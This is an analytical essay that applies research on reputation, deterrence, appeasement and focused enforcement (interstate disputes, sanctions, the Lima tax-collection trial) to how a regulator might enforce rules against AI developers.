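Ted Hopf studied how Soviet leaders interpreted American conduct in the Third World between 1965 and 1990. According to *Revisiting Reputation*, he found that they inferred nothing from that conduct about what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia. *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (Sartori 2016) quotes Hopf's conclusion that even after Vietnam, the "biggest postwar defeat", the Soviets saw the United States as "both capable and resolute".

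This is a problem for Schelling's argument, because the Soviet leaders were the audience he most wanted to impress. But the United States fought in Vietnam for years before it left, which could suggest resolve as easily as weakness. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo make a similar point about Egypt, which lost the Yom Kippur War of 1973 but showed its resolve by taking on a stronger opponent. They also cite John Orme, who argued that Soviet leaders did sometimes infer weakness when the United States failed to respond forcefully.

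Paul Huth and several co-authors found that states that had been conciliatory in one crisis did worse in later dealings with the same opponent. The studies covered long-running rivalries and great powers protecting allies, where an effect should be easier to find because the parties and often the issue stay the same. The political scientist James Fearon objected that the studies grouped states that had bargained well in an earlier dispute with states that had never had one, which exaggerated the effect. Huth's group also often found that bullying in one crisis led to worse results in the next, which a reputation for resolve cannot explain.

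### Two centuries of disputes

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo looked for effects beyond the original pair of rivals, using records of 2,332 militarized incidents between 1816 and 2001 that ranged from threats and border violations to wars. They counted a state as having a bad reputation if it yielded in a dispute without using force. The retreat had full weight in the following year and a tenth less in each later year, reaching zero after a decade. They then examined how often other states started new disputes with that state. They excluded disputes it started itself, because a government that has just backed down may pick a fight to restore its image.

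The table compares states that had yielded the year before with states that had not yielded in the previous ten years.

| What the state yielded over | New challenge | Change in likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | From any state | More than doubles |
| Anything | From states it had not yielded to | Rises by about 60% |
| Territory | Over territory | Rises more than fifteenfold |
| Something other than territory | Over territory | No statistically clear change |

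The 60% increase is the best evidence here for Schelling's claim about onlookers, because those challengers had not won the earlier concession themselves. The results for territory suggest that challengers mostly apply what they learn from one dispute to other disputes over the same kind of issue. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found much the same for disputes over who should govern a country, but not for disputes over policy, possibly because "policy" covers so many different quarrels.

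States faced more challenges after a retreat, with no clear difference between those that had since changed leaders and those that had not. In experiments by Renshon and colleagues, however, participants gave a country's past less weight once it had a new leader.

The evidence that firmness protects a state is weaker. A state that had not won a dispute by force in the previous ten years was 50% more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before, but only after controlling for how many disputes each state had been in. Fighting can also damage a reputation. *Dovish Reputation Theory*, a doctoral dissertation that includes experiments on members of the British Parliament, finds that a country may come out of a conflict weary, and that foreign observers who notice lower their estimate of its resolve. A regulator that wins a five-year lawsuit and then complains about the expense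 could likewise seem less willing to bring another.

States that yield may differ from others in ways that attract challengers anyway. Some are involved in more disputes, and when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo allowed for this, the estimated effect of yielding fell from a factor of more than two and a half to a little over two. They also compared each pair of states with itself in different years, so that a permanent difference, such as an old border quarrel, could not produce the result. Yielding still predicted new challenges, but this method cannot rule out temporary weakness as the cause. A state whose army is collapsing may yield this year and attract challengers next year even if nobody remembers the retreat. Dafoe and colleagues point out that the data may also understate how much a retreat can harm a state, since leaders may avoid the most damaging ones.

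These percentages make a large difference to whether a regulator should fight. In the earlier example with forty developers, a retreat raised each onlooker's chance of breaking the rule from 5% to 25%, and each violation did $10 million of harm, so retreating cost the regulator $78 million. Companies are not states, but if their chance of breaking the rule rose by 60%, as it did for uninvolved states, it would go from 5% to only 8%. The harm would then be about $12 million:

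39 × 0.03 × $10 million = $11.7 million

A regulator that would lose $40 million by punishing the violator would back down, so its threat would be a bluff. But if the onlookers' chance of challenging it rose fifteenfold, as it did in territorial disputes, that chance would reach 75%. Backing down would then do $273 million in harm, and the same regulator would certainly punish. Its decision depends mostly on how closely the other developers' situations resemble the violator's.

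### One deterrer and many targets

Most of those disputes were between states of many kinds, each with its own quarrels. Economic sanctions are closer to AI regulation, because one government threatens many targets with a similar penalty. Peterson (2013), in *Sending a Message*, examined American sanction threats from 1971 to 2000. Targets were less likely to give in if the United States had recently backed down when another target resisted. Somewhat weaker evidence suggests that they were more likely to give in if it had recently imposed sanctions.

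Mercer's theory predicts the opposite, that adversaries learn from firmness and explain away retreats. Peterson's result better fits the Bayesian example at the start, where one retreat lowered the observer's belief more than one punishment raised it. The result also suggests that a government that threatens sanctions freely but rarely imposes them will find each new threat harder to use.

When a government faces several separatist groups, each can watch how it responds to the others. If one region wins independence, others may demand it too. According to Sartori, Barbara Walter found evidence in 2006 that reputations matter in these conflicts. Sartori notes that the disputes are alike in many ways, since the same government faces much the same demand each time. Similarly, an AI regulator that grants one company an exemption may soon receive requests from the rest.

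*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that American sanctions against nuclear proliferation have looked like a failure because some of their deterrent effects leave no case to study. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible, and the United States began to impose them regularly. Since then, sanctions have not stopped states that already had weapons programmes under way, but most states that depended heavily on American trade and protection decided not to start one. The few that went ahead were isolated regimes with little to lose, so sanctions had the least effect on them.

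Suppose 20 states want nuclear weapons, but 16 of them depend too heavily on American support to risk sanctions. The other four start programmes and continue them despite sanctions. Anyone who counts only the cases where sanctions were imposed will find four failures and no successes, even though the threat of sanctions prevented 16 of the 20 programmes. A list of an AI regulator's enforcement cases could mislead in the same way, because it would contain the companies that were hardest to deter.

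The historical numbers are consistent with Miller's account. Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, reports that nearly a dozen countries began bomb programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since. Even South Korea and Taiwan, which faced serious military threats and had already started programmes, did not build bombs. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, attributes most of the decline to the American threat.

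This is good evidence that a general threat can deter many states at once, but it is less clear that reputation was the reason. The new laws and the regular use of sanctions began at about the same time, so it is hard to tell whether the law or what happened to other countries persuaded governments. Whether a state was deterred also depended on how much it relied on the United States, which Press could fairly count as power and interests. Either way, the practical lesson for an AI regulator may be that a penalty written into law and regularly imposed can deter companies that need the regulator's market or chips, but does little to deter those that don't.

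### When resolve changes between disputes

Sartori's model helps explain why similarity matters. A defender faces two consecutive disputes and may be resolute in one but not the other. In each dispute, a challenger proposes a settlement, and the defender either accepts it or fights. Suppose each dispute is over something worth $100 million. An irresolute defender will settle for $20 million, while a resolute one will fight unless offered at least $76 million. The challenger gets nothing from a fight.

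In the second dispute, the challenger can offer $76 million, which any defender will accept, and keep $24 million. It can also gamble on an offer of $20 million and keep $80 million if the defender turns out to be irresolute. The gamble pays unless the chance of a resolute defender is above 70%:

(1 − 0.7) × $80 million = $24 million

Fighting in one dispute gets the defender a better offer in the next only if its resolve is likely enough to last. Suppose the defender fought in the first dispute, showing that it was resolute then. If resolve lasts from one dispute to the next with probability 0.9, the challenger makes the generous offer. If that probability is only 0.6, the challenger makes the low offer, as it would if the defender had no reputation.

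It can also last too well. Fighting proves that a defender is resolute only if an irresolute one would have settled. But an irresolute defender that settles loses the chance to bluff its way to an extra $56 million in the second dispute, so it wants compensation. If it cares as much about the second dispute as the first, and its resolve stays the same with probability 0.9, its price for settling the first is:

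$20 million + 0.9 × $56 million = $70.4 million

The challenger would have to offer about $82 million to be sure that even a resolute defender would settle, so the lower offer saves it only about $11 million. If the probability were 0.75, the lower offer would save $28 million, and the challenger would have more reason to risk a fight. Sartori concludes that reputations are most likely to form when resolve is moderately likely to last. A challenger that expects to meet the same defender again has a further reason to take the risk, because it can use what it learns.

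Reputations are also unlikely to form when everyone expects much higher stakes next time. If the second dispute were twice as large, the irresolute defender would want about $121 million to settle the first, which is more than the whole dispute is worth. It would therefore fight, as a resolute defender would, and observers would learn nothing from the fight. Sartori applies this to Korea. If American leaders expected bigger crises in Europe, even an irresolute United States had reason to fight in Asia, so the Soviets had little to learn from its doing so. Sartori regards this as consistent with Hopf's finding, but it fits only loosely. It explains why firmness in Asia would not have impressed the Soviets, but not Hopf's finding that a defeat there did not impress them either.

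In the model, resolute governments also have a reason to care about reputation, because they may be less resolute later and will then want challengers to remember their earlier resolve. Sartori suggests that this was part of Mao Zedong's motive for shelling islands held by Taiwan's government in 1954, when he thought international trends were turning against China. The shelling did not achieve its aim. A government that expects to lose its control over the supply of advanced chips would have a similar reason to enforce its rules strictly while it still can.

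### Afghanistan, Ukraine and Taiwan

After the United States left Afghanistan in August 2021 and the Taliban took Kabul, many American politicians said nobody would trust American commitments to Taiwan or Ukraine. Good Authority, a political science website, describes surveys that D. G. Kim, Joshua Byun and Jiyoung Ko ran in early 2022 to test this. Americans reminded of the withdrawal thought foreigners would have less confidence in American military support, though the effect was small. The same reminder had no discernible effect on people in South Korea and China. When the researchers added that the withdrawal might let the United States move forces to East Asia, South Korean and Chinese participants became more confident in American promises.

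European allies had reacted in much the same way to the withdrawal from Vietnam, according to research by Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Spindel that Good Authority cites. Most welcomed it because they expected more American money and attention for their own defence. So an observer can take a retreat as evidence of weaker resolve, greater capability, or both. But South Korea has a defence treaty with the United States, and Afghanistan was not a formal ally. Good Authority points out that informal partners such as Taiwan and Ukraine might have drawn different conclusions.

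The withdrawal did hurt America's image. Myrick and Marble (2026), in *Foreign Policy Failures and Global Attitudes Towards Great Powers*, compared survey answers from 17,258 people in 24 countries during the month before and the month after Kabul fell. Approval of American leadership dropped by 4.7 percentage points, about a third of what it had gained when Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump. Approval of Russia and China did not rise. But these answers measure approval of America's leaders, and someone can think a government incompetent without expecting it to abandon its allies. The sample also did not include South Korea, Japan or Taiwan.

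When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine was a closer parallel to Taiwan, since neither had a treaty that obliged the United States to fight for it. Inkstick, a foreign-policy magazine, reports from polls that up to a quarter of Taiwanese people lost confidence in American military intervention after the United States sent Ukraine aid but no troops. The polls were taken over time, so other events may have contributed. Still, people in Taiwan could easily see their situation as similar to Ukraine's, while South Koreans had good reason to think theirs was different from Afghanistan's.

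Taiwan is the party that wants protection, so its views matter less for deterrence than whether China became more willing to attack. Myrick and Wang (2026), in *Today Ukraine, Tomorrow Taiwan?*, tested this with an experiment in China in March 2022. They separate the process into three steps: the potential challenger has to revise its opinion of the defender, expect the defender to behave similarly in a different crisis, and change its intentions as a result. Participants who read that the American response to Russia was weak thought the United States less resolute, but their attitudes towards Taiwan did not change.

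The participants were members of the public, and Chinese leaders may reason differently. The participants' views on Taiwan may also have been too settled for a description of events in Ukraine to change. A company that is undecided about an expensive safety test might change its plans more easily.

### When one AI case is evidence about another

Suppose a regulator drops its case against a company that began a large training run without a licence. Developers thinking of skipping the same licence will learn the most from this. If the results for territorial disputes are a guide, a company that owes the regulator an incident report will learn much less. The rule also has to be fairly specific for a reputation to carry over from one case to another. "AI safety" is probably too broad a category, just as "policy" was for disputes between states.

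The enforcing body matters because its officials, budget and political pressures tend to outlast a single case. Customs officers who police chip exports work under different pressures, so the licensing regulator's retreat is poor evidence of how they will act. Replacing the regulator's director might change little, if regulators are like the states in Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data. But a new government can break with the old one. A contributor to H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly forum that reviewed Miller's work, cites President Trump's reversal of the Iran nuclear deal as an example of how tempting such a break is.

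Developers also have reason to ask whether enforcement against them would be about as painful for the government as it was in the case they observed. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022) argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that observers can learn from very different events if acting was similarly painful in each. Their example is President Reagan, who fired 11,345 striking air traffic controllers in 1981 although the public sympathized with them. Several observers thought this made him look more resolute to the Soviets. In their main experiment, a leader's violent suppression of protests affected expectations about a future international crisis as much as having fought in an earlier one did. A second experiment confirmed that domestic choices matter, but it did not confirm that any single one matters as much as an international crisis.

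By the same reasoning, a government that broke up a powerful technology company despite threats to move jobs abroad would show that it might also withstand them over AI. This is harder to reconcile with the results for territory, where retreats over other issues had no clear effect. People who have just read a short description of a leader may connect events that a foreign ministry or a company's lawyers would treat separately. According to Goldfien and colleagues, observers also learn more from a case when the government cares a great deal about it for its own sake, because the government then has less reason to act just to impress others.

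A developer learns more from how a deterrer treats developers like itself. Goldfien and colleagues cite Marc Crescenzi's argument that a state learns most from how another state treats a third state when the third state resembles the observer. In AI, the similarities that matter are likely to include size, nationality and dependence on the deterrer. If a regulator gives way to a company that threatens to move its data centres abroad, that is useful information for a competitor that could make the same threat, but not for a small laboratory that rents all its computers from a domestic supplier.

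Press objects that a reputation is hardly ever worth fighting for if it carries over only to identical cases, because identical cases are rare. This objection is strong in international politics, where no two crises involve quite the same countries, terrain and interests. It is weaker when one agency applies a licensing rule to a dozen similar companies, whose lawyers will read each decision and argue that their client deserves the same treatment.

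## When punishing one challenger uses up the means to deter others

Punishing one developer may encourage others to challenge the government, just as a retreat may, if the punishment leaves the government with too little money, staff or political support to punish anyone else. Schelling's fifth premise was that a defender loses less by standing firm than it would lose from the challenges this prevents. That premise is easier to satisfy in the chain-store models than it often is in practice, because the defender in those models loses something in each fight but is always able to fight again.

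Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, assumes the defender has limited resources. He defines appeasement as making one-sided concessions to a challenger in the hope of avoiding or delaying a conflict. Machiavelli warned that a ruler who yields to a threat will only face more demands, but he applied this to a ruler with one enemy. He thought a ruler with several enemies would be wiser to give some territory to one of them.

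### A regulator and two developers

Treisman's model has a central actor, such as an empire, and two local actors, such as its colonies, who decide in turn whether to defy it. The centre could also be a regulator that charges two AI developers, A and B, a licence fee of t. A decides first whether to pay. If A refuses, the regulator can give way or fight, and a fight costs each side k. A tough regulator wins the fight and collects the fee, while a weak one collects nothing. B sees what happened to A and then faces the same choice. Only the regulator knows whether it is tough, but both developers know the probability p that it is.

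Suppose the fee is $15 million, a fight costs each side $10 million, and p is 0.8. If B refuses to pay, a weak regulator will give way, because there is nobody left to impress. A tough one will fight, since it gains $5 million by doing so. If B still thinks the regulator is tough with probability 0.8, its expected loss from refusing is $20 million, so it pays the fee instead:

0.8 × ($15 million + $10 million) = $20 million

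As in the chain-store model, a weak regulator therefore has a reason to fight A to hide its weakness. It would lose $10 million by fighting, but it would keep B's belief at 0.8 and collect $15 million from B. A can work this out and expects either type of regulator to fight, so it pays too. The regulator collects $30 million in total without fighting.

Treisman calls this a deterrence equilibrium. Without resource limits, it exists when t lies between k and kp/(1 − p), here $10 million and $40 million. Below that range, even a tough regulator would not fight. Above it, B would challenge, betting that the regulator is weak.

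### When the first fight weakens the regulator

Suppose that fighting A uses up some of the regulator's strength, so that even a tough regulator could then collect only t/α from B, where α is greater than 1. If α is 2, a tough regulator that has fought A would spend $10 million to collect $7.5 million from B. It would let B off, and B knows this, so B refuses to pay. B would have paid if the regulator had not fought A.

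If the regulator lets A off instead, a tough regulator can still collect the full $15 million from B. B again expects to lose $20 million if it refuses, so it pays.

| Regulator's response when A refuses | What B does | Tough regulator earns | Weak regulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fights A | Refuses | $5 million | −$10 million |
| Lets A off | Pays | $15 million | $15 million |

Both types of regulator do better by not punishing A, so B still believes the regulator is tough with probability 0.8, and the regulator loses no reputation by backing down. Treisman calls this an appeasement equilibrium.

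With limited resources, a deterrence equilibrium requires t to be between αk and αkp/(α − p). An appeasement equilibrium requires t to be at least k and at most the smaller of 2αk and kp/(1 − p). The table applies these conditions to the example, with fees in millions of dollars.

| How much a fight weakens the regulator (α) | Fees at which fighting A deters B | Fees at which letting A off deters B | The same, if B would take a fight as a sign of toughness |
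|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not at all) | 10 to 40 | None above 10 | None above 10 |
| 1.25 | 12.5 to 22.2 | 10 to 25 | 10 to 12.5 |
| 1.5 | 15 to 17.1 | 10 to 30 | 10 to 15 |
| 2 | None | 10 to 40 | 10 to 40 |

When α is 1.5, only appeasement equilibria exist for fees between $10 million and $15 million, because a fee in that range is worth one fight but not a second. The same is true between $17.1 million and $30 million, where the fee is high enough that B would rather risk a fight with a weakened regulator than pay, though a weak regulator may still fight A some of the time. Once α is more than twice p, always fighting A can't deter B at any fee.

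The last column matters because the results for high fees depend on an odd assumption. To find the widest range in which appeasement works, Treisman assumes that if the regulator unexpectedly fought A, B would conclude that it was weak. He acknowledges that this might seem unreasonable and also works out the conditions for appeasement if B would instead conclude that it was tough. Under that alternative assumption, most of the range disappears when a fight weakens the regulator only moderately. The case for letting A off is strongest when the fee is worth fighting for once but not twice.

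Even there, appeasement is not the only possible outcome. Treisman counts deterrence as an equilibrium only if a weak regulator would fight too, because he wants to study reputation rather than the effect of strength alone. In the $15 million example, A would also pay if it expected only a tough regulator to fight, since refusing would then cost it $20 million on average. A tough regulator would be willing to fight because it would end up with $5 million whether it fought A or conceded. If it conceded, B would take that as proof of weakness and refuse to pay.

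So the regulator's best choice depends on how B would interpret a concession. Levine and Ohanian, in *When to Appease and When to Punish*, reach a similar conclusion about responding to a small attack that may precede a larger one. In one equilibrium of their model, appeasement is a sign of strength, and in another it is a sign of weakness that invites the larger attack. A regulator that lets a violation pass to save resources would do well to make sure other developers know that a tough regulator would have done the same.

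Treisman also considers a centre that sets its own demands and can avoid some fights by asking less of those with little to lose from fighting. With p at 0.8, a regulator that hasn't been weakened could charge a developer at most four times what a fight would cost that developer. A company that would lose $10 million in court would pay up to $40 million, but a company that would lose only $5 million because it has a large legal department would pay at most $20 million. This assumes the regulator knows what a fight would cost each developer. If it doesn't, companies have a reason to look more litigious than they are, and the regulator could end up giving all of them discounts.

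### Britain's concessions and Spain's wars

Treisman uses two histories to show that the model is relevant, but says they do not test it. Between 1895 and the early 1900s, Britain gave way to the United States over Venezuela's border with British Guiana, the right to build a Central American canal, and the boundary between Alaska and Canada. Britain had little at stake in these disputes, a war across the Atlantic would have been very expensive, and British leaders were more worried about France and Russia. The *Saturday Review* warned that "perpetual surrender" would only bring more demands. But when a British force confronted a French expedition at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, Britain mobilized its navy and the French backed down.

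Britain's retreat over Venezuela did not persuade France that Britain would retreat everywhere. That fits Treisman's claim that observers learn little from a concession that even a resolute power would have made. It fits Press's theory equally well, since France may simply have compared the British and French navies and judged that Britain cared more about the Nile than about a jungle border in South America. Treisman also stresses that the Boer War drew 300,000 British troops to South Africa, but that war began in 1899, after both the Venezuelan retreat and Fashoda, so his argument about those earlier disputes has to rest on Britain's fear of needing its forces elsewhere.

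The shortage was more obvious in the 1930s. In December 1937 the British Chiefs of Staff warned that they could not foresee a time when Britain could defend the empire against Germany, Italy and Japan at once. In 1934 Neville Chamberlain, then in charge of the Treasury, had proposed spending less on imperial defence and more on an air force to deter Hitler, and had suggested giving up the defence of the naval base at Singapore. This is close to the model, in which concessions in Asia would free resources for deterrence in Europe, but Chamberlain lost the argument.

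Historians disagree about why Britain then appeased Germany. *When states appease* stresses that Chamberlain faced strong partisan and electoral pressure to spend money at home. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* defines appeasement as concessions meant to avoid war at least in the short term, and rejects the traditional view that it was a naive search for lasting peace. A government might want that delay to arm against the same challenger rather than to save its forces for others. The model also leaves out what a challenger gains from a concession. The annexation of Austria and the break-up of Czechoslovakia made Germany stronger.

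In the early 1600s the Duke of Lerma, chief minister to Philip III of Spain, made peace with England, signed a truce with the Dutch rebels and arranged a marriage alliance with France. From 1618 his successors reversed his policy because they thought Spain had to fight to preserve its *reputación*. The Count-Duke of Olivares, Philip IV's minister, warned in 1635 that losing Milan, Flanders or Germany would bring down the rest of the monarchy. Spain fought in Bohemia, the Netherlands and Italy, and went to war with England and France.

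The other challengers were not deterred. While Spain was fighting in Italy, funding for its forces in the Netherlands fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628 and occupied part of Brazil in 1630. Catalonia and Portugal revolted in 1640, and Naples and Sicily in 1647.

Spain's experience is good evidence that repeated fighting can exhaust a state without frightening its enemies, but it supports the model's mechanism less well. The Dutch had been at war with Spain again since 1621, so their victories show more about how a weakened state loses ground than about how its weakness encourages new challengers. The revolts in Catalonia and Portugal were partly a reaction to the taxes and central control that Spain imposed to pay for its wars. Fighting for reputation therefore helped create those challengers, whereas in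 the model it only makes an existing challenger bolder. A regulator could similarly create challengers if it raised its fees on every developer to pay for a lawsuit against one.

### American missiles after the war with Iran

The United States faced the same trade-off in 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026), American forces fired more than 1,500 Patriot air-defence interceptors during the war with Iran, leaving fewer than 830. They also fired about 40% of their interceptors for THAAD, a system that stops ballistic missiles. At current production rates, replacing the Patriot interceptors would take about three years, and replacing the THAAD interceptors about two. President Trump reportedly called off a major attack on Iran in July because interceptors were short, so the war had left the United States less able to act even against Iran itself.

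Whether it also emboldened other rivals is less clear. Park (2026), in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, describes a "window of vulnerability" until stocks recover, and Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, warned that rivals might doubt American deterrence. Brookings' *Why lower munitions stocks won’t undercut deterrence of China* considers the shortages highly unlikely to lead to a great-power war. Another Brookings article, *Do low munitions inventories invite aggression*, explains that even experts' early estimates of a war's length and death toll are often off by 100% or more, so a rival that attacked because of low stocks would be gambling.

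This differs from the model, in which B knows exactly how much the first fight has weakened the regulator. A challenger that has to guess will be more cautious. The shortage was also limited to certain advanced weapons, and the United States still had plenty of ordinary shells and bombs. By November, *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026) rated some stocks as in good shape and a few as critically short.

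### What an AI deterrer uses up

Covert sabotage, which Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on, is probably the easiest means of deterrence to exhaust. A state that spoils a rival's training run through a software flaw may be able to do so only once, because the rival will look for the flaw and fix it. Other developers may then check their own systems for the same flaw. Similarly, a government that reveals how it knows about a secret data centre may lose the informant or the intercepted communications it relied on.

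Investigators are different because they become available again when a case ends, and they return with more experience. Until then, an agency with enough staff for one large case a year can't start another. Political attention also comes back, though less reliably. A minister who spends six months defending a penalty against a popular company has less time for other violations and may not want to do it again. Allied governments may support one costly set of export restrictions but resist the next, especially if their own companies are losing sales.

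How quickly these resources recover can determine whether the regulator should fight. In the $15 million example, a fight left a tough regulator able to collect only half the fee from B. If it regains half of its lost capacity within a year, and B's decision comes a year after A's, it can collect $11.25 million by spending $10 million on a fight, so it would fight again. B would expect to lose $17 million by refusing, so it would pay, and fighting A would therefore deter B. CSIS's *Reindustrialization and Great Power Competition* similarly treats the capacity to replace weapons as part of deterrence. A regulator has more reason to punish an early violation if it expects the next one in two years rather than next month.

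Some means of enforcement grow with use. If a court confirms that a regulator may demand the weights of a dangerous model, the regulator can cite that ruling in every later case and spend less on each. A first investigation also teaches the regulator's staff where companies keep their training records. Treisman briefly considers fights that leave the centre stronger and finds that appeasement is then never an equilibrium. But if the regulator loses in court, the ruling shows every other developer how to avoid the penalty, and the damage could last far longer than a shortage of staff.

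The same punishment can do both. A long lawsuit may establish a precedent while keeping the agency too busy to pursue anyone else. In the earlier example with forty developers, punishing a violator cost the regulator $40 million and backing down cost it $78 million, so it punished. Suppose the lawsuit also ties up its investigators for a year, and the other developers, knowing this, become more likely to break the rule, with the chance rising from 5% to 20%. That adds an expected $58.5 million in harm:

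39 × 0.15 × $10 million = $58.5 million

Standing firm now costs $98.5 million, so the regulator should let the violation pass. If the other developers' chance of breaking the rule rose only to 10%, standing firm would cost $59.5 million and would still be worth it. A precedent that made later cases cheaper would strengthen the argument for standing firm.

Treisman notes that appeasing a challenger, even to save resources, is never rational if the challenger could destroy the deterrer in a single round. A project close to building superintelligence might be such a challenger. If a government has only one covert way to stop such a project, using it against a smaller violation to look resolute would be a serious mistake.

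## Focused deterrence against many offenders at once

A regulator that lacks the resources to punish every developer can still choose which ones to threaten, and in what order. Police forces and tax offices have also long faced more offenders than they can pursue, by a wide margin. One answer is focused deterrence, which means making credible threats directly to a few named offenders instead of spreading enforcement thinly over everyone.

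### Why the same rule can be widely kept or widely broken

Suppose a rule applies to ten AI developers, and the regulator has the capacity to detect and punish two violations a year. Each developer would gain $50 million by breaking the rule, and the fine is $100 million, so a violation pays whenever the risk of punishment is below 50%. If more than two developers break the rule, the regulator picks two of them at random. The risk to any one developer then depends on what the others do:

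| Other developers who break the rule | Risk of punishment for one that joins them |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 9 | 20% |

Each developer will comply if it expects the others to comply, and will break the rule if it expects them all to break it. A situation where everyone complies can last for years, and so can one where everyone offends, with the same developers, fine and regulator. The regulator punishes two developers a year when everyone offends, without deterring any of them, and punishes nobody when everyone complies.

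In the bad situation, the regulator's threat is only 20% credible because the regulator has too many violators to deal with, not because anyone doubts its resolve. In *When Brute Force Fails*, a report on crime control, Kleiman (2005) called this enforcement swamping and compared offenders to prey animals that find safety in numbers.

The obvious remedy is more capacity. If the regulator could punish six developers, each would face a 60% risk of punishment even if all ten broke the rule, so all ten would comply and the regulator would punish nobody. It might need the extra capacity for only a year, because a capacity of two is enough again once developers expect one another to comply. But a regulator with this problem cannot easily triple its staff.

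### Publishing an order of punishment

Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer showed in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009) that a regulator can escape the bad situation without extra capacity. Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) explains this with two people, Al and Bob, who can each pay $10 to comply with a rule or risk a $15 penalty. The authorities can punish only one of them. If both break the rule, each has an even chance of the penalty and expects to lose $7.50, so both break it. But if the authorities announce that they will punish Al whenever both offend, Al complies. Bob is then the only possible target, so he complies too.

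The same announcement works for ten developers, even if the regulator can punish only one. The developer at the top of the list is certain to be fined if it offends, whatever the others do, so it complies. The second developer expects this and knows it would be next in line for the fine, so it complies too, and the same reasoning applies down to the tenth.

The regulator has to see violations when they happen, and the fine has to exceed the gain for each developer on the list. Developers also have to believe that the regulator will follow the order. If they suspect it would skip a politically powerful company at the top, the second company cannot be sure that the regulator has abandoned its old habits, and the argument no longer applies to that company or those below it.

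The developers could also defeat the list by agreeing to share the first developer's loss. If all ten broke the rule together, the first would lose $50 million after paying its fine, and the other nine would gain $50 million each. Those nine could cover the loss by contributing about $5.6 million each. Street gangs and taxpayers could hardly organize such a scheme, but ten large companies could, although a written agreement to share fines would be dangerous evidence against them.

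Some developers will break the rule whatever happens. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being one of these, and nobody knows which they are. With a capacity of one, the seventh developer on the list still complies, because there is a 53% chance that the first six have not used up the regulator's capacity. For the eighth, the chance is 48%, so it breaks the rule, and so do the two below it. With a capacity of two, the chance that the regulator has capacity left is 77% even for the tenth developer, so this small reserve is enough to make the last three comply as well.

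The argument also requires developers near the bottom of the list to reason many steps ahead. The tenth has to predict what the ninth will do, which depends on what the ninth thinks the eighth will do, and so on up. Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024) note in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* that people in laboratory experiments rarely reason more than two or three steps ahead.

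### Concentrating on a few at a time

Kleiman and Kilmer's method of dynamic concentration does not depend on such long chains of reasoning. The regulator concentrates on a small group until it complies, then uses the freed capacity to threaten a larger group. With a capacity of two, it could begin by naming three of the ten developers. Each would face a 67% risk even if all three broke the rule, so they comply. The next year, the regulator names three more and keeps the original three at the top of its list in case they relapse. It covers all ten in the fourth year.

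In the meantime, the developers that the regulator has not yet named break the rule freely. There are seven violations in the first year, four in the second and one in the third, compared with ten every year under the old policy. The regulator might reasonably accept twelve late incident reports in exchange for lasting compliance, but it cannot wait until the fourth year if each violation is the publication of a dangerous model's weights.

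The method also works only if compliance frees capacity. An investigator who has nothing to investigate can move on, but an auditor has to spend time on a company even if it turns out to be innocent. Lando and Shavell (2004) showed in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* that focusing can help even when compliance doesn't free capacity, and even if every group breaks the law equally often. In an earlier version, they suggested that a tax office might do better to audit people whose names begin with A to M more often than everyone else.

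To see why, suppose an agency can audit 20 of 100 companies, and each company complies only if its chance of an audit is above 50%. If the agency spreads its audits evenly, each company has a 20% chance of an audit and none complies. If it audits only within a group of 39, each company in the group has a 51% chance and all 39 comply. Concentrating audits helps here because the companies all have the same threshold. If their thresholds were instead spread evenly between zero and 100%, 20 companies would comply whether the agency imposed a 20% risk on all 100 or a 50% risk on 40. If every threshold were 50% but the agency could audit 60 companies, it would do best to spread its audits evenly, because each company would then have a 60% chance of an audit and all 100 would comply.

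Auditing the same half of the alphabet every year is unfair. Choosing the targets at random would partly solve this problem. According to Kapon and colleagues, Edward Lazear and later economists argued that an agency with little capacity may deter more people by announcing crackdowns on randomly chosen targets than by enforcing the law evenly. A regulator could draw 39 companies by lot each January and publish the list. No company could complain of being singled out, and nobody would take being listed as a sign of guilt. But the companies left out would know that they wouldn't be audited that year. This matters little if the rule concerns routine record-keeping, but a great deal if a company can schedule a forbidden training run for a year when it won't be audited.

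### A trial with tax debtors

Kapon and colleagues tested a ranked list in Jesús María, a fairly affluent district of Lima, between April and September 2021. There, 13,432 property taxpayers had missed a payment. The district could send thousands of legal notices a month but could seize money from only about 400 bank accounts. It usually threatened most debtors at once, waited, and then seized money mainly from those who owed the most.

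The researchers randomly assigned half the debtors to this procedure and half to a ranked list. The city told the 400 people at the top of the list that it would seize their money if they did not pay by a deadline, on average six weeks away. The next 400 had twelve weeks to pay and were warned that they could move up at any time. The city told everyone else on the list only what they owed, what the penalty was, and that they too could move up. As people paid, others moved up to take their places.

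Over five months the city collected 9.2% more from the ranked group than from the other, or about 7.5% more after adjusting for a few very large payments. It seized money from almost the same number of people in each group, 533 and 531. The difference in collections is the most direct evidence that the order of threats matters, because capacity was the same for both groups and people were assigned to them at random.

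The trial gives less support to the idea that people comply because they foresee their turn coming. Reaching the top of the list made debtors much more likely to pay. Being in the second group had only a small effect, and being told they were lower still made people slightly less likely to pay. The city got its results by moving people to the top of the list and threatening them there. AI companies employ lawyers who can reason further ahead than a householder can, so a published order might have more effect on companies lower down, but those companies would also see more quickly that a low place put them at less immediate risk.

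Another difficulty was that even people who intended to pay took weeks to do so. Kapon and colleagues give the example of a city that can seize money from 20 people every ten days. If it threatens 20 people at a time and all of them pay, it collects from 100 people in 50 days. If it threatens 50 at a time and only 60% pay, it collects from 150 in the same time, and can still punish the 20 in each batch who refuse. So the city can do better by threatening somewhat more people than it could punish if they all refused.

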